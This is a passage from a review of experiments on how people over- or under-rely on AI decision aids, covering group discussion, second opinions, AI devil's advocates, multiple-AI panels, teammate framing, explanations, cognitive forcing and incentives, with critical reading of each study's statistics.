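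Lu and colleagues chose those three workers because they often agreed with the AI, so a typical worker's errors would overlap less with the AI's. Three others, who matched the AI about half the time, made errors at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong (49 and 47 percent). But their answers were little better than chance, so they would be of little use as advisers even though their errors were nearly independent of the AI's.

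Berger and colleagues found the same kind of overlap in their much larger collection of human judgements. A difficult case is still difficult when people work separately from the aid.

### What groups do with an AI's advice

Discussion could correct an aid's mistakes if one person notices a problem and convinces the others. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals who used an AI's advice with groups who discussed it. The 326 online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The advice came from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several US states have used.

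Each participant first practiced on cases with feedback to learn how often the tool was right. Then 93 people judged six new cases alone, while the others judged them in 92 groups. Group members saw the same profile and prediction, discussed them in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer. All groups started with three members, but 43 ended up with two because people dropped out or stopped responding.

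The groups followed the AI more often than individuals did. When the AI was right, groups rejected its prediction 24 percent of the time and individuals 37 percent. When the AI was wrong, groups accepted its prediction 68 percent of the time and individuals 53 percent. Discussion therefore reduced underreliance and increased overreliance by similar amounts. Accuracy was 57.8 percent for groups and 55.3 percent for individuals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

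That result depends on how good the tool was. Groups scored 13 percentage points higher than individuals on cases where the tool was right and 15 points lower where it was wrong. These differences cancel out when the tool is right about 54 percent of the time, and it was right on 57 percent of the cases in the pool. If the differences stayed the same with a tool that was right 90 percent of the time, groups would score about 10 points higher than individuals overall but would still miss more of the tool's errors.

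In the chat logs, the AI's prediction seems to have influenced groups in several ways. The first message in each chatroom gave the prediction, and many groups began by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Some members cited it to support a view they already held. When members could not persuade each other, they sometimes deferred to it. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Other groups never mentioned the prediction.

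Breaking ties in this way could account for most of the increase. Suppose that each group member leaned towards the AI's answer as often as people working alone did. Suppose also that groups of three went with the majority, while groups of two went with the AI whenever they disagreed. The result comes close to what Chiang and colleagues observed:

| Share of decisions that matched the AI | AI right | AI wrong |
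|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 63% | 53% |
| Groups, as calculated | 77% | 65% |
| Groups, as observed | 76% | 68% |

The calculation is rough, because it treats all cases as equally difficult and some groups lost a member partway through. It also does not rule out persuasion or loafing. But it shows that a group can rely more on an aid than its members would alone, even if nobody's opinion of the aid changes. This can happen simply because the group has a rule, even an unspoken one, of following the aid when members disagree. A group that responded to disagreement by looking again or asking someone else would not have this problem.

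When groups correctly overruled the AI, their members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. This could matter in jobs where overruling a machine takes some courage. But groups overruled the AI's errors less often than individuals did, so they may have overruled it mainly in the clearest cases, where anyone would feel more confident.

Chiang and colleagues also looked at whether more varied groups did better. They measured how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge had affected each member's earlier predictions. Groups whose members differed more on this measure relied on the AI less, but they were no more accurate.

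### Second opinions

Another approach is to pass on only the second person's answer, without any discussion. Lu and colleagues tested this with the film reviews. In their first experiment, 428 people judged all 20 reviews with the AI's advice. Some saw only that advice, while others also saw the answer of one worker from the earlier test, chosen from those who had agreed with the AI often, about half the time, or rarely.

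The second opinions reduced overreliance and increased underreliance in every group. When peers often agreed with the AI, participants followed its wrong advice about 12 percentage points less often and rejected its correct advice about 6 points more often. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller effect applied to many more reviews and roughly cancelled out the larger one. Lu and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy. On these figures, second opinions would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

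Participants followed the AI less when a peer's second opinion disagreed with it, whether the AI was right or wrong, but they did not follow it more when the peer agreed. The second opinion seems to have worked as a general warning about the AI. Participants did not use it to work out which reviews the AI had misjudged.

The second opinion was also often poor. Based on the agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report, the peers who often agreed with the AI were right on about 72 percent of the reviews, while the other two sets of peers were right on only 52 and 42 percent. A better-informed second person might have helped more.

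Participants also worked very fast. The median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review of about 290 words. Most participants can't have read the reviews in full, so the results mainly show how people combine two pieces of advice when they barely look at the evidence. They may not apply to a radiologist who has a colleague's opinion and time to study the scan.

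In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The source made no significant difference. Underreliance again rose in all four groups that received second opinions, and two of those groups were significantly less accurate than people who had only the AI's advice.

The third experiment let 336 people request a second opinion when they wanted one. Lu and colleagues hoped that people would ask mainly when the AI was wrong, and so would not needlessly doubt its correct advice. But only about a third of those who had the option ever used it. Together, the groups with the option rejected correct advice significantly more often than the group without it, and the fall in overreliance was not significant.

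Results were better among 31 people who had requested at least one opinion from peers who often agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues matched them with similar people who could not request opinions. The requesters followed wrong advice 47 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for their matches, with no significant rise in underreliance. The requesters' accuracy was 73 percent and their matches' was 69 percent, but the difference was not significant.

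This is the most promising result for second opinions, but it came from an exploratory analysis of a small, self-selected group. Participants were matched on age, education and similar traits, but people who ask for help may also differ in how carefully they work. With only 31 pairs, the analysis could also have missed a moderate rise in underreliance. Among the 44 people who requested opinions from peers who rarely agreed with the AI, overreliance fell and underreliance rose, as in the earlier experiments. Requesters were also only slightly better than chance at choosing when to ask. Those in the more successful group asked on 51 percent of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47 percent of those it got right.

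### An AI devil's advocate

A group that settles too easily on an aid's answer might benefit from someone whose job is to argue against it. People often play this role unconvincingly, and it can make them unpopular. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the job to GPT-3.5, a language model much weaker than current ones. In their experiment, 350 participants in 120 groups again predicted reoffending with an AI's advice. This time each person made a prediction before seeing the advice, and each group decided by majority after the discussion.

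There were four versions of the devil's advocate. It argued against either the AI's recommendation or the view that most members had started with, and it either posted a few critical questions at the beginning or took part throughout, responding to what people wrote.

Chiang and colleagues compared each of four versions of a devil's advocate with ordinary discussion on three outcomes. Only the version that argued against the AI throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, and one result barely under the usual threshold (*p* = 0.047) among twelve comparisons is weak evidence. No version significantly changed how often groups followed wrong advice, and none significantly increased how often they rejected correct advice. The experiment therefore gives no clear sign that a devil's advocate reduces overreliance or causes underreliance.

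The design may explain the modest effect. The model had the AI's recommendation but no information about how the AI had been trained, and it objected whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Like Skitka's "Verify" prompt, its objections did not indicate which advice to doubt. The AI's specific weakness was that its training data left out Black defendants with few previous offences. A model given this information could have focused its objections on those cases.

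The extra argument also had drawbacks. Groups with the most successful version of the advocate wrote about 200 more words than groups without one. These groups were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance the lowest of any group and found their teammates' contributions less useful than members of ordinary groups did. Some participants began to ignore the advocate when it repeated itself. A team that judged the method by how well its meetings seemed to go would probably drop it.

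### Advice from several AIs

An organisation can add machines instead of people. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AIs. In their main experiment, 260 participants judged 50 cases each. Depending on their group, they predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone would want a second date. They answered, read each AI's prediction and explanation, and then answered again. Each AI was right on exactly 70 percent of the cases, but the AIs made different mistakes.

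With three AIs instead of one, accuracy rose from about 71 to 74 percent for income and from about 64 to 68 percent for dating, but did not change significantly for reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any of the three tasks.

People's responses depended heavily on whether the AIs agreed. The figures below come from the groups with three AIs and cover cases where a participant's first answer differed from that of the panel's majority.

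| Task | Gave up a correct answer: AIs unanimous | Gave up a correct answer: AIs split | Kept a wrong answer: AIs unanimous | Kept a wrong answer: AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 10% | 54% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 46% | 69% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 41% | 63% |

When one AI dissented, people abandoned correct answers much less often and kept wrong ones much more often. In all three tasks, lower overreliance came with higher underreliance. Dissent therefore seems mostly to make people keep the answer they already had, although Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views to encourage reflection. When five AIs split three to two, people were no more accurate after reading the advice than before.

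The comparison also overstates the effect of dissent itself. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign unanimous and divided panels at random. The AIs agreed on some cases and not others, and these cases probably also differed in difficulty. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants.

People can take agreement among advisers as stronger evidence than it is. If three AIs that are each right 70 percent of the time made their errors independently, their majority would be right 78 percent of the time, and with five AIs this would rise to 84 percent. But Tsuchiya and Baba drew all their AIs from a single model trained on one set of 500 cases. Advisers with a common origin tend to make the same errors, as two pilots do when they read the same false message. Such advisers may all agree because they share one mistake, and most participants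 who had the right answer gave it up when the AIs were unanimously wrong.

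## The machine as a teammate

Another approach is to redesign the aid itself, rather than add a second person or more AI advisers. Working with it would be more like working with a good colleague, who gives reasons, admits doubts and answers questions. Supporters can point to aviation, where changes in how crew members work together have helped make flying safer.

### What a teammate design adds

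By the 1970s, mechanical failures had become much rarer, and most airline accidents involved crew mistakes. One aircraft ran out of fuel, and another crashed while a faulty landing gear indicator distracted its pilots. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains crew members to share information, speak up and check one another. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, proposes extending these methods to machines.

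In one routine from this training, a pilot states an intended action, a colleague verifies it, and both watch the result. During the false engine fire in the NASA simulator, the routine would have given the second pilot a set moment to read the instruments before the shutdown. The training also assumes that everyone makes mistakes, which makes it easier to point them out.

Most of the other features depend on two-way communication. The aid displays its confidence and its reasons, and the pilot can question it or enter facts it lacks. For example, when a passenger falls ill and the crew must choose another airport, the pilot may know more about the nearby hospitals than the software does. Two-way communication should prevent commission errors by showing the pilot which recommendations to doubt, something Skitka's "Verify" prompt could not do. But it works only if the aid displays lower confidence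 when it is wrong.

Working agreements set out in advance who does what and under which conditions. They should prevent omission errors, because the pilot knows which instruments nobody else is watching. Shively and colleagues give the example of automation that follows a route by itself unless it detects a possible hazard, in which case it alerts the pilot and waits for confirmation. This agreement would not prevent an omission error if the automation failed to detect the hazard, because the pilot would receive no alert. To guard against that, an agreement has to leave some monitoring to the pilot.

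Several smaller features address particular errors:

- The aid continuously shows whether it is working as intended, so that a pilot does not mistake a failed sensor for a lack of problems. This should prevent some omission errors, though only when the aid can detect its own failure.
- The pilot can enter a plan and have the aid estimate its risk, fuel use and arrival time. Forming a plan before seeing a recommendation should make commission errors less likely.
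- Pilot and aid have an agreed threshold for interruptions. An aid that suggested a new route at every shift in the wind would teach pilots to ignore it, so this should reduce underreliance.

The US National Academies' 2022 report *Human-AI Teaming*, written for the Air Force, also strongly emphasized making the machine understandable. It distinguished displays of what a system is doing now from explanations of why it produced a given output. The displays should mainly help people notice omissions, and the explanations should help them question wrong advice.

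The comparison with human crews is weaker for overreliance, where the pilot listens to the machine too readily. Airlines introduced the training partly because captains did not listen to junior colleagues, who were often afraid to speak up, and Shively and colleagues accordingly ask how to make sure that a pilot listens to the machine. Verifying each action before taking it would help with overreliance, but greater openness to a colleague's suggestions could make it worse. Shively and colleagues proposed these features without testing them.

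### A robot partner and the defects it missed

In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people search carefully when a reliable robot has already searched. Forty-two students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 blurred images of circuit boards. As in Cymek's experiments with hidden letters, the software recorded how much of each image the students uncovered with the mouse and for how long.

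One group worked alone. The other group received each board after an industrial robot arm called Panda appeared to photograph it and mark its defects in red. The researchers told these students that they and the robot were a team, and that they should find any defects it missed and remove any wrong marks. The robot's marks were scripted, and it did not inspect the boards. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session and 19 of 24 in the last quarter, or 94.8 percent overall.

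The robot's partners found an average of 3.30 of the five unmarked defects, and the lone inspectors found 4.23. This means the partners missed 34 percent and the lone inspectors missed 15 percent. But the two groups appeared to search equally hard. Both uncovered about nine tenths of each image, and by the end of the session both spent about 11 seconds per image. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups reported putting in a lot of effort and feeling responsible for the task.

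Cymek and colleagues suggest that people paired with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to the parts they uncovered. They cite earlier research in which most pilots looked at the display showing the active flight mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

This is a problem for any measure of oversight that records only whether someone looked. A hospital can log how long a doctor kept a scan open, and a bank can require staff to open every document before approving a loan, but neither record shows that anyone took in the contents. An auditor with the logs from this experiment would have rated the two groups equally thorough. Counts of checks, like those in the 2016 chemical plant experiment, have the same limitation. A more direct measure is the share of known errors that people catch.

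The difference between the groups is uncertain because the experiment was small. The printed averages imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of about 0.1 to 1.8 defects, and the paper's rank test is significant at the 5 percent level only if it is one-sided. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the students signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one about working with a robot and one about visual inspection.

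If the difference is real, it may have little to do with teamwork. The robot's partners had gone through 240 images in which it missed no defects, while the lone inspectors had been finding defects throughout. People search less effectively for things they rarely find. No group received the same marks from something presented as ordinary inspection software, so the experiment cannot show whether presenting the robot as a partner made any difference.

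### Calling the machine a teammate

To test the effect of the presentation, researchers have to give people the same output under different descriptions. *Can computers be teammates* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which 56 students ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a bottle of salt tablets, by their importance for surviving in a desert. The students then saw a computer's ranking, exchanged comments with the computer about each item, and ranked the items again.

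The researchers varied two things separately. They told half of the students that they belonged to the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the rest that they were working as individuals. They also told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count.

The team name had no detectable effect, though a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate one. Shared evaluation had a large effect. Students who expected it moved their final rankings significantly closer to the computer's, by about 0.9 standard deviations according to the printed statistics. They also rated the computer's information higher in quality, although everyone had received the same information.

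The program produced the computer's ranking by rearranging each student's first ranking in a fixed way. For example, it always moved the item in second place to fifth. The computer's ranking was therefore no better informed than the student's own, so the extra conformity did not come from better advice. Nass and colleagues did not score the rankings for accuracy, so the experiment does not show how often shared evaluation led people into error.

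Participants with a partner in Cymek's 2018 experiments also checked less when the pair was evaluated together. This matters for machine teammates because a person and a machine can depend on each other through divided work or through shared evaluation. Dividing the work keeps the person in touch with the raw information, but sharing only credit and blame may lead the person to follow the machine more and check it less. A designer can divide the work without evaluating the person and machine together.

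A much larger experiment tested the effect of calling an AI an employee. Emma Wiles of Boston University and three colleagues recruited 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. According to Fortune (2026), every manager reviewed the same document, which contained several errors. The researchers attributed it to a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee".

According to the abstract of Wiles's research paper, managers whose organisations already list AI on their organisation charts found 16 percent fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee than when it was labelled an "AI tool". Wiles found little evidence of an effect among other managers. Two published summaries, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) and *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026), put the reduction at 18 percent and give the impression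 that the effect is general.

That subgroup included about 23 percent of the managers, or roughly 290 people. If they were spread evenly over the three descriptions, the comparison between "employee" and "tool" involved fewer than 200 people. The result suggests that the label matters when people have reason to take it seriously. However, the researchers did not choose at random which organisations listed AI on their charts, and those that did may differ from others in many ways, such as how much they already use it. The result therefore cannot establish why these managers responded differently.

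The managers in this subgroup requested additional review 44 percent more often and saw themselves as less accountable for the result, so their response was not simply greater trust in the AI employee. It resembles social loafing among people. The extra reviewers might catch some of the errors the managers missed, but they would also use up some of the time the AI was meant to save. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, adds that the employee framing did not increase adoption of AI, so an organisation could have these problems without the expected benefit.

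Other experiments on such labels measure attitudes, so they are weaker evidence about overreliance. In one, students who read about an AI "teammate" credited it with more ability to plan and act than students who read about an AI "tool" did. The students had no advice to accept or reject, so their answers do not show whether they would have followed wrong advice from the AI.

Two-way communication is harder to test than a label, because a conversation also changes what information people receive. A clean test would give everyone the same advice, let only some of them question the aid, and compare how often people in each condition followed the advice when it was wrong. The devil's advocate experiment by Chiang and colleagues came fairly close, and found no significant effect on how often groups followed wrong advice. But the language model in that experiment was used to criticise another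 AI's recommendation, whereas a machine teammate would discuss its own.

### Advice from a person and advice from an AI

If presenting a machine as a colleague changes how people use it, they should also respond differently to identical advice from a person and from an AI. Three online experiments published in 2022 tested this with loan applications, simulated X-rays and images from a fictional chemical plant. Participants received ten recommendations, which the researchers attributed to an AI, a conventional decision support program or an experienced colleague. Half of the participants received one recommendation that was obviously wrong.

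In these experiments, participants trusted the human colleague more than the AI from the start. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their trust in the colleague between 79 and 85 and their trust in the AI between 66 and 76, depending on the task. One bad recommendation did not lower trust in the AI more than trust in the colleague. Both results differ from earlier research, which had suggested that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and lose trust in them sharply after a mistake. The difference in trust did not always affect behaviour. In the loan experiment, participants followed recommendations from both sources equally closely.

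These experiments reveal little about overreliance because the researchers excluded everyone who followed the wrong recommendation exactly. They did so because they said they could not tell too much trust from a lack of attention. This removed 77 of the roughly 450 people who had received that recommendation, or about one in six. The published averages therefore leave out the clearest candidates for overreliance.

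*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) included many more wrong recommendations. In the study, 295 people judged whether 80 faces were photographs of real people or AI-generated images. Each face came with guidance, attributed to either people or an AI, that was right exactly half the time.

| Supposed source | Agreed with correct guidance | Agreed with wrong guidance |
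|---|---|---|
| AI | 30.5 of 40 | 17.9 of 40 |
| People | 30.2 of 40 | 16.7 of 40 |

The source of the guidance made no significant difference to how often participants agreed with it overall. When the guidance was wrong, they agreed with the AI on an average of 1.2 more faces out of 40, or 3 percentage points. The printed standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 point less agreement with the AI to 7 points more, so a large difference is unlikely, at least for this task. Some of the agreement was not reliance, because participants would have misjudged some faces without any guidance. Those who said they had ignored the guidance still agreed with it on 14 of the 40 faces where it was wrong.

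Pearson and colleagues also found that participants with fewer negative attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones when their guidance was labelled as coming from AI. They found no significant relationship among people given human guidance, and suggested that AI advice may be uniquely able to bias people. But finding a significant relationship in only one group does not show that the relationship differed between the groups.

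In the film review experiments by Lu and colleagues, attributing a second opinion to a person rather than another AI likewise made no significant difference. People report different levels of trust in humans and machines, but in these short online tasks the source had little effect on what they did. Making an aid seem more human is therefore unlikely to help people notice its mistakes much better. The experiments did not involve long working relationships, in which a machine's manner might matter more.

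### Better joint results with more overreliance

Researchers often judge a human-machine team by whether it achieves complementary performance, meaning that the person and the aid do better together than either does alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person and to fall short when it was the AI.

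Even when a team does achieve complementary performance, its members may still overrely on the aid. Suppose that an aid is right in a share *a* of cases. The person ends up right in a share *r* of those cases, and corrects a share *s* of the aid's errors. Their joint accuracy is

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

The aid alone would score *a*, so the team beats it when

(1 − *a*) × *s* > *a* × (1 − *r*)

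For the team to do better than the aid alone, the person has to correct more errors than they introduce. If the aid is right 95 percent of the time, and the person catches one in ten of its errors and never overrules correct advice, the team is right 95.5 percent of the time. That is better than the aid alone, and probably better than the person alone, but nine out of ten of the aid's errors still get through.

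The circuit board experiment shows how this can happen. In the last quarter of the session, the robot marked 19 of 24 defects and its partners found another 3.3 on average. If the partners left its correct marks in place, the teams found 93 percent of the defects, compared with 79 percent for the robot alone in that quarter and about 80 percent for people working alone over the whole session. The teams did better even though the partners missed more of the unmarked defects than people working alone did. If the partners had searched as well as those people, the teams would have found about 97 percent.

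In other experiments, joint accuracy rose even as people corrected fewer of the AI's errors. In *AI Knows Best* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI was right on 80 percent of the items. The table compares people's judgements without AI with those they made when they saw its verdict, highlighted passages and written reasons. The column for cases where the AI was right can be calculated from the other two.

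| Group | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers without AI | 71% | 78% | 46% |
| Online workers with AI | 77% | 92% | 16% |
| Tutors without AI | 70% | 75% | 48% |
| Tutors with AI | 73% | 84% | 28% |

The online workers scored higher overall with AI than the tutors did, but they also followed its errors more often. The tutors kept more of their independent judgement and scored lower because they also rejected more correct advice. Neither group did as well as the AI alone. The tutors might be the safer choice in a job where the AI's rare errors did the most damage, which a comparison of overall scores would not show. The design may have encouraged reliance, since the AI was always right on the first five items in each condition.

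The used car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows why overruling an AI less often can raise the joint score. Across all four displays, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so their overrides lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

People and AI can also do much better together than either does alone. For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On each question studied here, the human players agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and a randomly chosen AI's answers 59.4 percent, but the final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time. Following the correct AI whenever at least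 one of the two was right would have scored 77.6 percent.

The conditions were unusually favourable. The question writers deliberately combined material that is hard for people with material hard for AI, so each could often supply what the other lacked. The players were experts, and they got better at choosing between conflicting AI answers as the tournaments went on.

The tournaments also tested, on a small scale, whether displayed confidence helps people decide which advice to follow, as the proposals for machine teammates assume. Teams were right only 52.3 percent of the time when they revised an answer based on the AIs' confidence scores, compared with 92.4 percent when they used their own knowledge of the subject. The teams chose which questions to decide in each way, so the questions may have differed in difficulty. But different AIs' scores were not comparable, and a team choosing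 between two confident AIs learned little from them.

Gor and colleagues reported an overreliance rate of only 1.7 percent, which is how often teams that started with the right answer gave it up for a wrong one from an AI. Teams started with the right answer less than half of the time, so these cases made up about 0.7 percent of all decisions. In another 50.7 percent of decisions, the team had no answer or no confidence in its answer. Teams then adopted an AI's answer 96.3 percent of the time, and the adopted answer was right 73.4 percent of the time. These figures imply that about 13 percent of all decisions ended with a wrong AI answer that the team had little basis for judging.

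Whether those decisions count as overreliance depends on the alternatives. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they judge whether its answer or their own is more likely to be right. A trivia team with no answer of its own should take the AI's, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. A pilot or doctor without an answer can often check another instrument or order another test, so accepting the aid's answer every time would be overreliance, even though doing so in a quiz would give the same high joint score.

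## Training, prompts, explanations and incentives

Having a colleague or a machine partner does not guarantee that anyone checks an aid's output. Organisations can also try to change how people check it by warning them about errors, adding explanations, making them think before they accept advice, or tying pay and accountability to accuracy.

Most of these measures take effect only when the aid gives advice, so they may prevent commission errors but not omission errors.

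### Warnings and practice with failures

The simplest measure is to tell people that an aid can be wrong. In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a review of research on decision biases written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) concluded that a warning alone does not remove a bias, but that training with feedback on people's own decisions has had some success. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training student crews about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

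Warnings can make people check an AI's advice more thoroughly. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI's help. Those who learned that the AI might make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who did so made better decisions.

Experiencing automation failures during training seems to reduce complacency more than only hearing that the automation is imperfect, according to research cited by Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu. But practice with failures can also discourage people from using a useful aid. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 116 people in which those who saw a system's weaknesses first relied on it less and made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but underestimated what it could do.

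In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used bids to measure how an AI tool's errors affect people's reliance on it. They showed 577 US adults the tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram.

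| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool kept succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

I calculated the last column. Bids fell by only 6 cents while the value of the tool fell by 20, and people undervalued the tool most when it was most accurate. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have disliked the risk of losing money. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not how carefully people checked it. Still, it suggests that showing people errors makes them more reluctant to use a tool in general, which is different from teaching them which outputs to doubt.

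### When explanations help

An explanation should let a person judge whether an AI's advice is sound. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias, with a total of 19,774 participants, and found that explanations often fail to reduce it. People tend to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

In one study, 92 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps tended to increase overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. The overall differences between groups were not significant, however. Changing how much detail an explanation gives does not reliably solve the problem. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, explanations with little information were especially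 misleading when the AI was wrong. In a study of hiring decisions with 1,403 people, complex explanations made the task more mentally demanding and the information harder to process.

The review summarises the studies without combining their results into an average effect, and it excludes conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their research on explanations. It therefore shows that explanations can fail in many settings, but not how often they fail or by how much.

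Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed a reason why explanations can fail to reduce overreliance. A person who receives advice can accept it, check it or do the task alone. Accepting takes almost no effort, so an explanation will change behavior only if it makes checking much easier, and many do not. For example, to check an AI's written argument about a passage, a person may have to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question unaided.

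"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" (2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people overrelied on the AI equally whether or not they saw an explanation. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people who saw explanations overrelied less. Overreliance fell further when the explanations were easier to follow, and also when correct answers paid more.

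*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar argument about earlier research. It sorts 29 tests of explanations by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Explanations did so in five tests, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation typically showed which words or features had influenced the AI. In 21 of these, the person and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the remaining three, they did better together, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

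Fok and Weld found this pattern by sorting the studies after the results were known, and deciding whether an explanation allows verification involves judgement. They also compared joint performance, which can improve even when overreliance does not fall. Later results fit the theory reasonably well. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which showing part of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution reduced it more, as one would expect if complete solutions are easier to check. In the used car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, extra verdicts and written explanations gave people no quick way to check whether a car was overpriced, and people made fewer justified overrides.

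For many decisions, no explanation can make the answer easy to verify. A person can check a path through a maze by tracing it to the exit, but nobody can confirm on the day of a hearing that a defendant will reoffend. Even where a valid explanation would prove an answer right, a flawed one may not prove it wrong. If an AI shows a maze path that runs through a wall, the maze may still have another way out.

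People may also skip a check that is easy to make. Skitka's students could easily check the aid, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. Vasconcelos and colleagues could reply that checking seemed to offer those students little benefit and took attention away from steering. That is plausible, but the theory is hard to refute if its supporters can decide after each result how demanding or worthwhile checking seemed. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers deliberately changed how demanding and worthwhile checking was.

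### Answering before accepting advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. The approach comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with AI advice. People had to give their own answer first, ask for the advice if they wanted it, or wait before it appeared.

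In the experiment, 199 people chose substitute ingredients for meals. According to Romeo and Conti, the forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants trusted and liked them less. Accounts differ on whether the forcing designs also caused underreliance. Romeo and Conti report that people did about equally well with either approach when the AI was right, while Vasconcelos and colleagues write that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice.

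Studies of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists show a similar trade-off. Seeing the AI's advice first improved diagnostic accuracy but made wrong advice more influential. When the doctors answered first, some held on to their initial judgement even when the AI contradicted it, and others became complacent after the AI agreed with them. Answering first does not eliminate overreliance. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people do this, and many participants still gave up correct answers.

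More recent tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thinking. In the 2021 experiment, too, people who enjoy such thinking benefited more. Forcing may therefore be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept advice without examining it.

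What people are asked to think about also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

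The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Participants, however, thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful, so an organisation that chose between these prompts by asking its staff would probably choose the less effective one. Combining the exercises had no clear benefit and may have been harmful.

Unlike Skitka's "Verify" prompt, questions about assumptions give users something specific to look for, such as whether the AI has misunderstood the audience for a report. But users can learn to answer routine questions without thinking, and a single experimental session is too short to show whether that happens.

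If people must give a full answer before seeing the AI's advice, a decision takes about as long as it would unaided. An organisation that adopted an aid to save time would lose much of the time saved if it applied this rule to every case. It could instead apply the rule only when the stakes are high or the AI's confidence is low.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Even a person who knows exactly how accurate an AI is may have reason to rely on it too much. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) blame the way ordinary experiments and workplaces reward decisions. A correct answer usually earns the same reward whether the person worked it out or just accepted the AI's answer, but working it out takes effort.

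Let *p* be the AI's chance of being right and *q* the person's chance when working alone. If a correct answer earns a reward *R*, a wrong one costs a penalty *L*, and working alone takes effort worth *c*, a person who weighs only these costs and benefits accepts the AI's answer when

*p* ≥ *q* − *c* / (*R* + *L*)

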